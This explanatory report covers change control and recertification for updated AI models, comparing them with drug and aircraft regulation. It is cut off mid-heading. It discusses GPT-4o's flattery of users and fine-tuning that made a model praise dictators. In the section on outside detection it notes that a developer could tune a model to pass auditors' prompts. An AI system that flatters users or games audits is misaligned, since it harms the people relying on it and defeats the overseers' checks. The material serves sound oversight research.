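# When an updated AI model needs a fresh review: change control and the certification of modified systems

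## What change control is and how AI models are updated

Change control is the procedure by which an organisation records, grades, reviews and releases changes to a system that has already passed a safety review. Aircraft makers, medical device companies and drug manufacturers all work under such rules. The rules exist because a regulator or safety team approves the exact version of a product it examined, and the product then changes, for example when a supplier stops making a part or engineers fix a fault. Somebody has to decide whether the old approval still covers the new version and, if it doesn't, how much of the examination to repeat.

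*Annex 15* (European Commission, 2015), part of the European Union's rules for drug factories, defines change control as a formal system in which qualified people from the relevant disciplines review "proposed or actual changes" that might affect the validated status of equipment or a process. Validated status means there is documented evidence that the equipment or process works as intended. Because the definition includes any change that might affect this status, the review has to begin before anyone knows whether the change does.

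Developers of AI models now often face the same decision, because a company can change the model behind its chatbot several times in a few months.

### A heater in four versions

Suppose a company makes a gas heater for homes. Inspectors approve version 1 after a **full review**, a safety examination of the whole system as if it were new. A year later the company fits a different thermostat and submits version 2. This time the inspectors do a **limited review**, which examines only the change and the parts it affects (here, the thermostat and the gas valve it controls) and relies on earlier evidence for the rest. Version 2 now holds a **derivative approval**, one that rests partly on the approval of an earlier version.

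Version 3 has a thinner casing and version 4 a larger burner, and each passes a limited review. The inspectors could compare version 4 with either of two earlier versions. The **predecessor** is the version in use immediately before the change, in this case version 3. The **reference version** is the last version that had a full review, which is still version 1. Suppose each of the three changes made the outside of the heater 4 degrees hotter, and the inspectors accept a rise of up to 5 degrees. Each new version passes when compared with its predecessor, but version 4 is 12 degrees hotter than version 1, the only version examined as a whole. This build-up of small differences is called cumulative drift, and the European Commission tells drug manufacturers to look for it when they periodically recheck their equipment.

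AI developers issue something close to derivative approvals too. In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of its model o3 that spends longer on each question. For safety details, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* refer readers to o3's system card, the developer's published account of the model's safety testing, because both products use the same underlying model. That reasoning is fair for risks that depend only on the model, but weaker for risks that grow with the time a model spends on a problem, since OpenAI changed that time.

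### The two errors

Reviewers who ask for too little let a harmful change reach the public. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, a modified airliner that crashed twice, and in a very different way with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users.

Requiring a full review of every change also does harm by delaying improvements, including safety fixes, though accident reports don't capture this harm. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, to recognise signs of mental and emotional distress better and to point people to crisis services where appropriate. If a full review had delayed that update by three months, people in distress would have kept talking to the older model during that time. Drug regulators face a similar problem. In exceptional circumstances, where the balance of benefit and risk for patients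 is strongly favourable, the European Commission lets a manufacturer start routine production before it has finished validating the process. The manufacturer must justify and document the decision, and must still have enough data to show that each batch meets its criteria.

The harm done by too little or too much review depends on the product. A fault in an aircraft can kill hundreds of people in a few minutes, while delaying a new variant mostly costs money, because airlines can keep flying the old one. It therefore makes sense to lean towards more review for aircraft, at least for changes that aren't safety fixes. A badly made drug harms patients one at a time, sometimes so slowly that doctors don't connect the cases, and a recall can't undo the doses patients have already taken. But delaying a change to how a drug is made can also kill patients, by leaving them without a medicine that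 has no substitute.

Faults in a chatbot spread quickly, but developers can also remove them quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and an update can reach a large share of them within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that fully returning to the earlier GPT-4o took about 24 hours. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

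So there is some case for reviewing chatbots more lightly than aircraft, but it has limits. A developer can reverse an update only after somebody notices the fault, and the reversal doesn't undo what people have already done on the model's advice. The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall these models after release.

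### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, its **weight**, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Large models have billions of weights or more. The model's behaviours result from the weights taken together, and engineers don't write those behaviours down anywhere as they would in an ordinary program.

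In the first stage, pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so developers have good reason to keep improving an existing base model.

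The later stages together make up post-training, and OpenAI has described how it does this for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the base model, or trains it further, on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from several **reward signals**, which might separately measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

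The developer also decides how much each signal counts, and this choice can matter as much as the signals themselves. The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum. Take two invented answers to someone who asks whether a business plan is sound. A blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent and approval for 20, the blunt answer gets 0.80 and the flattering one 0.66, so training pushes the model towards bluntness. If accuracy counts for 40 per cent and approval for 60, the scores become 0.60 and 0.78, and training pushes the other way. The answers and their ratings are the same in both cases. (These percentages are settings that engineers choose. They are not the weights inside the model.)

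Finally, a developer can change the **system prompt**, the written instructions it places ahead of each conversation. This changes how the model behaves without any training. OpenAI did this on 22 January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Developers can also change other settings without changing the weights. Earlier that month, while shortening the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on answers, OpenAI mistakenly reduced one of the longer thinking-time settings, and it did not restore that setting until 4 February.

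### What a refresh alters, and how often

A **post-training refresh** updates a deployed model by further training an existing base model, without repeating its pre-training. The developer changes the example answers, the reward signals or the balance between them, which in turn changes the model's weights. The update may also include a new system prompt. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that each of its updates to GPT-4o involved new post-training, and that it often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model for evaluation.

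OpenAI issued five major updates of this kind in GPT-4o's first year, from May 2024. The pace in 2026 was faster. At least six updates between February and October changed a ChatGPT model and left its name as it was:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, clearer advice |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better tone in follow-ups, fewer teaser phrases |
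| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, more natural in conversation |
| 24 June (reported) | GPT-5.5 Instant | More conversational, better at advice |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers, fewer factual mistakes |
| 29 October | GPT-6 | More concise, less flattering |

OpenAI's log lists the first three updates. It omits the June update, which Mirchandani (2026) reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*, and the August update, which OpenAI announced separately in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The October update appears in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot's collection of the company's notices. These notices describe the effect on answers but rarely mention the method, so we can only infer from OpenAI's 2025 account that most of the six updates involved new post-training.

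Between refreshes, OpenAI also replaced whole models. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default on 5 May, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026), and was updated twice within about seven weeks. GPT-6 followed in October (Moon, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, 2026). After the August refresh, two different models shared the name GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI updated the one in ordinary chat but not the one behind its Work and Codex products.

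### Parts and weights

Limited reviews work for heaters and aircraft because inspectors can examine their parts separately. An inspector can remove a heater's new thermostat, test it on a bench and work out which other parts depend on it. A language model's behaviours can't be separated this way because they share the same weights, so training aimed at one behaviour adjusts weights that the others depend on.

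An update meant to change only a model's tone can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the model's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. The warmer models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. But their scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, apart from one small model's drop on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. A reviewer who checked only the tone and reran those tests would probably have passed most of the models.

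*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a well-behaved model was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code and started to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The paper's experiments suggest that a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, present before the fine-tuning, carries the bad behaviour across subjects. When the researchers blocked those patterns during training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that later training can also weaken or overwrite safety behaviour that a model learned earlier.

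Not every update does unintended damage. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of their models towards a colder style on the same conversations, accuracy mostly held up or improved. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) traces the insecure-code effect to the late part of training, after the model has learned the task, and finds that stopping early can avoid it. But a reviewer can't tell from a description such as "warmer tone" whether an update has done such damage, so somebody has to test the retrained model, including on behaviour the developer never meant to change.

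*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sensibly argues that when a model changes materially, claims about its outputs need new evidence, but reviewers can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the surrounding workflow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that each update may invalidate earlier evidence, and proposes claims that compare the new version with the old. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, would allow targeted tests for minor changes and require a renewed evaluation when core behaviour changes. That rule is hard to apply to a language model, because finding out whether core behaviour has changed requires a fairly broad set of tests.

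### The order of the steps

The decision about a changed system runs through the same steps whether the product is a heater or a model:

1. Record exactly what the reviewers examined. Without this, nobody can say what has changed.
2. Grade the change by its size and kind.
3. Trace its effects on parts that the engineers did not touch.
4. Choose the earlier version to compare it with, whether the predecessor or the reference version.
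5. Pick the route of review, from a note in the file to a full review. Regulators sometimes settle this in advance for changes that a manufacturer can foresee.
6. Test the new version against the chosen one, with limits fixed beforehand.
7. Release it, and check afterwards that the change did what its makers intended. The European Commission asks drug manufacturers for this last check where appropriate, even after the responsible staff have reviewed the data and approved the change.

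## Recording what was reviewed, including prompts and serving software

Inspectors who approve a gas heater can file its drawings and parts list so that anyone can later check a heater against them. Software engineers can check a file against its recorded hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. For a program that runs on the customer's own machine, the hash identifies nearly everything a review covered. A chatbot on a company's servers has no single file to hash, because its answers depend on the weights, the prompt, separate filters, and the software and chips that run the model. The company can change any of these without renaming the product.

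In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) treat all of these parts together as the system's **configuration**. They call a safety finding "bound" if a later reader can trace the product's name to the configuration that the evaluators tested. If the name now leads to something else, the finding is "unbound". It may still be true of the system the evaluators tested, but nobody can tell whether customers are using that system. A regulator then has to either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or always assume that the product might be unreviewed.

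### The items to record

For an AI product the record needs at least these entries:

| Item | What it is | How a change can alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The connection strengths that training adjusts | Any behaviour may shift, including ones the developer never meant to change |
| System prompt | Written instructions ahead of each conversation | One added line can change the model's tone, opinions or quality of work |
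| Memory | Earlier messages, notes about the user, the model's own past reasoning | The model forgets, repeats itself or relies on an outdated note |
| Tools | Web search and other programs the model can call | The model can take new actions or draw on text nobody reviewed |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that check requests and answers | Harmful answers get through, or harmless ones don't |
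| Sampling settings | Rules for choosing each word from the model's probabilities | Answers become more varied, more repetitive or garbled |
| Number format | The precision of the stored weights and the arithmetic | Rounding tips close choices between words and can lower accuracy |
| Routing | Rules that send each request to a model and a server | Some users get a different model or a badly configured server |
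| Serving code | Software that prepares requests and runs the model | Bugs corrupt the model's inputs or its answers |

Sampling settings matter because the model assigns a probability to every possible next **token** (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software draws one. The main setting, temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software takes the most likely token. Number format matters because computers round. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3009, rounding to three decimal places makes them equal. The software may then take the second one, and the rest of the answer continues from there. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save money, which engineers call quantization.

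Developers sometimes change one of these items for every customer at once. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that on 30 October the company changed how its service for building AI agents condenses the earlier part of a long conversation. The service now does this in the background unless the customer turns that setting off. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, came with monitoring that can stop a conversation for review. A business that recorded only the model's name would have no record of the change or the monitoring.

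A developer doesn't have to send every changed entry back to the reviewers. In drug approvals, the details that a manufacturer may not change without telling the regulator are called established conditions. An AI developer could mark the equivalent entries in its own list.

### Edits to Grok's prompt

The system prompt is among the easiest entries to change, and several went wrong publicly in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its model Grok that answers posts on the social network X. In February, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company removed the line once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, since xAI left its prompts open to view.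 But it was the public that caught this edit, after it had gone live.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody edited Grok's prompt again. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Neowin (2025), whoever made the edit bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported, to add further checks to stop employees changing them without a review.

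The July failure had a different cause, an update to code upstream of the Grok bot. xAI made the update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and it brought back a set of instructions that the company had retired. Grok began posting extremist replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk at first blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later said, in a statement quoted by Wccftech, that the cause was in the upstream code and was "independent of the underlying language model".

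Both explanations may be true, but only xAI's identifies a change that a reviewer could have looked up. Comparing the weights before and after would have shown no difference. Checking the current prompt file might not have helped either, because the code added the retired instructions. So the record has to include the full text that the live software assembles and sends to the model.

Prompt edits are also a quick way to repair a model. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI changed the system prompt after users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before giving its own opinion. OpenAI made an emergency edit to GPT-4o's prompt in April 2025. A developer can log and test an edit even when the repair is urgent.

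### Faults in the serving software

A model's answers can get worse even when nobody changes its weights or its prompt. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began complaining about worse responses, and the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults.

One was a routing error. Anthropic had set up some servers for very long inputs, and from 5 August a fault sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to them. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines, and the share grew, reaching 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to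 the same server. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the share never rose above 0.18 per cent.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured another group of servers, which then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A few users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious errors in code. The problem lasted until 28 August for two models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

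The remaining fault arose from a mismatch in number formats. Claude computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the software that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip) moved some of the arithmetic to 32 bits. Different parts of the system could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped altogether. Anthropic had patched a symptom of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the patch, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the patch had also been hiding a bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. No record could have listed that bug, since nobody knew about it, but a note of what the patch was for might have prompted someone to test its removal more thoroughly.

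Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its score on a task can stay steady while individual answers get worse. The faults also affected platforms at different rates, which made the complaints look random, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. Live testing is necessary because a test on a correctly configured server can't show that users' requests are going to a different one.

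In spring 2026 Claude Code users complained again, this time because of changes in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour away. A bug cleared it at every turn from then on, and Claude lost track of why it had done things.
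- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25.

The new prompt line, which asked for shorter answers, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic took the line out. The company now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. That goes further than the review xAI promised in 2025. The extra testing seems justified, since a human reader would approve a request for shorter answers without much scrutiny.

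None of the three changes affected customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. A record therefore has to name the product as well as the model.

Bugs can also invalidate a customer's own testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a fault in the code that prepares images for them. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The model names did not change, so anyone who finished testing on 24 September had results for a version that processed images less well than the one now in use under the same name.

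### Snapshots and moving names

A **snapshot** is one fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Other names, such as chat-latest, point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* says that this name leads to the model currently in ChatGPT, that the underlying snapshot will change regularly, and that customers should use a different model in finished products. OpenAI's developer changelog lists updates to chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The June and August dates match the two refreshes missing from the ChatGPT release log.

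Suppose a hospital tests a tool for summarising doctors' notes on chat-latest and approves it on 1 October. Six days later the name points to a different version, with no error message, and the hospital has tested a model that its staff no longer use. If the hospital had chosen a fixed snapshot, its tests would have stayed relevant until OpenAI withdrew that snapshot. OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) records a notice on 2 June that OpenAI would withdraw several image models on 1 December, which gave customers six months to validate a replacement. But a hospital that stayed on an old snapshot would miss improvements in newer ones, including safety fixes.

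OpenAI's API reference, in a copy at Apidog, recommends that customers choose a fixed model version and write their own tests. It classes changes in a model's behaviour between snapshots as "backwards-compatible" because a customer's software will still run. That is the wrong standard for someone who has validated a medical product, because the software can run perfectly while its advice gets worse.

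Some models have no dated version to choose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to keep behaviour consistent, but lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra. In an earlier *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for dated versions of GPT-5 so that published results would stay valid. The user didn't mind if the prompt stayed hidden, as long as it didn't change. That would be enough for many customers, but a safety reviewer would also want to read the prompt.

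Even a dated model name may not specify the whole configuration. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent OpenAI the same request under six model names, four of them dated. Each reply carried a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind it. Across 11,600 replies per name, the dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of the replies. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and some of the variation may come from differences between machines that don't affect the answers.

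### Detecting changes from outside

Customers can't inspect a developer's servers, so researchers have tried to infer changes to a model from its answers. In an early attempt, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran benchmarks on versions of ChatGPT. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, object that those versions were already known to be different, so the study couldn't show that a model had changed while its name stayed the same. Running benchmarks also takes thousands of queries.

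Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, or to the same service on two dates, and collects a set of answers from each. Sampling is random, so even identical models will give different answers. The auditor therefore checks whether answers within a set resemble each other more than they resemble answers in the other set. Gao and colleagues score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they match, and then calculate:

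distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If nothing has changed, the distance should be close to zero. With invented averages of 0.30 and 0.32 within the sets and 0.25 between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 0.50 = 0.12. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the distance each time, to see whether chance could produce a figure that large.

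With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median chance of 77.4 per cent of catching alterations such as quantization. In summer 2024 the team applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model altogether. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed, and the paper discloses this.)

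Hourly monitoring by this method would still cost about $146 a year for each service. Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, costs $0.14. It uses the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens, which some APIs return. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records these values. They vary between requests, partly because the chips process many users' requests together, so the auditor averages each token's values over a number of requests and compares the averages from two periods. The score is the mean size of the changes, so changes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for three tokens give a score of 0.2. The auditor again uses shuffling to rule out chance. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

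The team then monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When it asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, though one of the latter said it makes changes regularly. The team found no changes on 19 OpenAI services. This is some reason to think many of the shifting codes Ristea and Mavroudis saw have little effect on answers. But the two teams collected their data in different years, and Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

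*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned. The method searches for prompts on which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability. At temperature zero, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other, and a tiny change in the weights is enough to make one clearly more likely. If only one of the tokens now appears, the model has probably changed. Over 23 days the researchers found eight lasting changes on 53 services. One of them matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model with twice as many parameters, so a customer could have specified the version number and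 still received a different model.

GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities or let customers set the temperature, so neither of these cheap methods works on it as published. Auditors would have to compare whole answers instead, as Gao and colleagues do.

Buying access through an unofficial reseller adds the risk of getting the wrong model from the start. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 such services from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but about 37 per cent through the resellers. Tests for such substitution work well when the auditor can also query the official model. *KBF* (2026) reports a method that caught all 155 swaps tested and raised no false alarm in 16 checks of unchanged models. Subtler differences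 are harder to judge. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers also alter a model's output through undocumented sampling settings and default prompts, which an auditor has to allow for.

An outside test can show that something has changed, but not which item on the list changed or whether safety suffered. A developer that knew the auditor's prompts could also tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using secure hardware that registers the weights and settings when a server starts and then signs every answer. Any change to the configuration would produce a different certificate, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal the weights. This would require the developer's cooperation and equipment that AI companies don't yet have at the necessary scale. For now, reviewers depend on the developer's own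 list and should at least keep a dated copy of it with each approval.

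## Grading a change by size: aviation's rules for modified aircraft

Once a company has a record of what the reviewers examined, it can compare a proposed change with that record and decide how serious the change is. Aviation regulators sort changes into grades by seriousness, and each grade has its own route of review.

A **type certificate** is a regulator's approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one after the applicant shows that the design meets the safety standards in effect on the date of the application. Because the FAA keeps amending those standards, each certificate comes with a list of the exact versions the design had to meet, called its certification basis. A manufacturer that modifies the aircraft usually wants an **amended type certificate**, which approves the new model as a variant of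 the old one. (A company that modifies another firm's aircraft applies for a supplemental type certificate, under the same rules.)

Grading an aircraft change therefore determines how much of the aircraft to examine again and which edition of the standards to apply. Similarly, if the government had tightened the limit on carbon monoxide after version 1 of the gas heater went on sale, the inspectors would have to decide whether fitting a new thermostat obliges the company to meet the new limit.

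### The four grades

| Grade | Legal test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (section 21.93) | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness | The manufacturer can approve it by a method the FAA accepts, before sending any data |
| Major but not significant | Any larger change that passes the test below | Limited review of the change and what it affects, under older standards if the manufacturer prefers |
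| Significant (section 21.101) | The design loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold | Limited review under the latest standards, with some exceptions |
| Substantial (section 21.19) | So extensive that it needs "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" | A new type certificate, with the whole aircraft meeting current standards |

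*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), contains the legal text for the first three grades. Whether a change is minor depends on its effect on the aircraft, so engineers can't grade it by the size of the part. The regulations also grade some effects separately. A modification that might make an airliner louder counts as an "acoustical change" whether it is otherwise minor or major.

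For a major change, the applicant must supply data and show that the change and the areas it affects comply. An **affected area** is an unchanged part whose safety or compliance depends on the change. The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written by a committee that advises the FAA, gives the example of a small aeroplane with a longer cabin. Even if the manufacturer keeps the same seats, the cabin interior becomes an affected area, because the extra length alters how people get out and what happens to them in an emergency landing.

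A change is automatically significant if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that the design no longer keeps its general configuration (its basic layout) or its principles of construction, as when composite wings replace metal ones. The second is that the change invalidates the assumptions used for certification. For example, if the FAA approved an aeroplane on the assumption that it would never fly in icing conditions, allowing it to do so invalidates that assumption, even if the aeroplane looks the same.

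The second criterion causes more disputes. The committee's draft examples for small aeroplanes classify an emergency landing system, which lands the aircraft without the pilot, as not significant. A note beside the entry says some people at the FAA may disagree, because connecting the system's motors to a simple mechanical brake creates a new way for the brake to fail, by coming on without a command. Another comment says that needing a safety assessment does not make a change significant. Both comments treat the brake as needing a check, and the disagreement is about whether a new kind of failure invalidates an assumption of the original approval.

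The FAA must also consider earlier changes when it judges whether a new one is significant. The FAA's committee describes an aircraft that gains 9 per cent in maximum take-off weight when the manufacturer adds a row of seats. The manufacturer then updates the cockpit displays, and later adds another 10 per cent in weight. Neither of the first two changes updated the standards for loads and structure, so reviewers must measure the weight from the original model. The committee adds the percentages and grades an increase of 19 per cent. Historically, about 10 per cent has separated significant changes from the rest, so each increase might have been judged not significant on its own.

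### The procedure in eight steps

The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), better known as Advisory Circular 21.101-1B, turns these tests into a procedure. Applicants may use another method, but those who choose this one must follow all of it. Suppose a manufacturer wants to carry more passengers by inserting an extra section into the fuselage:

1. **Identify the change.** The manufacturer names the exact approved design it is starting from, which the FAA calls the baseline product, and describes the change in broad terms.
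2. **Check that the change is not substantial.** If it is, the manufacturer has to apply for a new type certificate.
3. **Decide whether to use the latest standards anyway.** A manufacturer that accepts them for the change and everything it affects has no exception to argue for.
4. **Sort the changes into related and unrelated groups.** Extra emergency exits belong with the longer fuselage. A new weather radar fitted at the same time probably doesn't.
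5. **Decide whether each group is significant.**
6. **List the standards.** The manufacturer identifies the affected areas in detail and proposes an edition of each relevant standard.
7. **Consider exceptions.** For a significant group, the manufacturer may argue that a newer standard would add little safety or would be impractical.
8. **Check that the resulting list is adequate.** If the aircraft has a novel feature that no standard covers, the FAA can write special conditions for it.

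The manufacturer classifies the change first, and the FAA decides whether the classification is right. This gives the manufacturer some influence over the result, especially in the fourth step, because several small groups of changes are less likely to look significant than one large group. The committee addresses a version of this problem in its discussion of supplemental certificates, where it wants reviewers to assess modifications as a single change if one can't be installed without the other.

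### Four ways to keep an older standard

A manufacturer can avoid having to meet the latest edition of a standard in four ways. It can show that the change is not significant, or that the change does not affect a particular area. For an area that a significant change does affect, it can argue that the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety, or that meeting it would be impractical. In each case, the older standard can't predate the one already in the certificate, and the FAA has made some later standards compulsory for existing designs.

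Whether compliance is "impractical" depends on more than technical difficulty. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), the notice that introduced the present system, lists the factors to weigh: how often the hazard occurs, how severe it could be, how well compliance would reduce it on this design, and what resources compliance would take. An expensive redesign could therefore still be practical in the legal sense if it deals with a frequent and deadly hazard.

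Manufacturers can point to an older design's safety record to show that a newer standard adds little. One commenter on the draft objected that a clean record proves little about very rare failures. The FAA replied that it would use the record of the version in question and would not credit an old design with the record of a newer one. That is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the objection about rare failures. If a fault causes one accident in every 10 million flying hours on average, a fleet that has flown 1 million hours has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record.

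### Why the FAA rewrote the rule

Before the early 1940s, a manufacturer that fitted a different engine to an aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate. This was little burden because the standards changed slowly, so the new application used nearly the same ones as the original. When technology and standards began to change faster, the FAA's predecessor decided to require a new certificate only for quite extensive changes.

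By the 1990s manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and more variants of old ones, some of them descended from models certified 25 years earlier. The FAA was concerned about how changes accumulated from one variant to the next. Manufacturers could generally keep using the standards in the original certificate unless the FAA showed that those standards were inadequate for the change. They could therefore develop what was essentially a new aircraft without meeting the standards for one.

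The 2000 rule reversed the starting point. An applicant now begins with the standards in effect on the day it applies and must justify using anything older. The FAA kept the old starting point for most light aircraft, those of up to 6,000 pounds, after owners and small companies that modify them complained that the cost of meeting new standards would discourage people from improving old aeroplanes.

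In another respect, the rule became less strict on paper. The old text listed changes that always required a new certificate, such as a different number of engines. The FAA removed the list because it had granted so many exemptions over the previous 25 years, and kept only the general test for a substantial change.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority thought the new rule still left two gaps. Parts unaffected by a change could stay on outdated standards indefinitely, and the authority wanted a point at which manufacturers had to update them too. It also wanted reviewers to measure accumulated changes from the original design. The FAA kept its exception for unaffected parts, arguing that redesigning parts with a good record could be unreasonably expensive and might introduce new faults. It also chose to judge a change's significance against the latest certification basis, which an earlier variant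 might already have updated.

The FAA's worry that redesigning a part could introduce new faults is fair, but the British authority's second request was only about measurement. A regulator can decide how thoroughly to examine a variant by comparing it with the original, without requiring a redesign.

### A test with five characteristics

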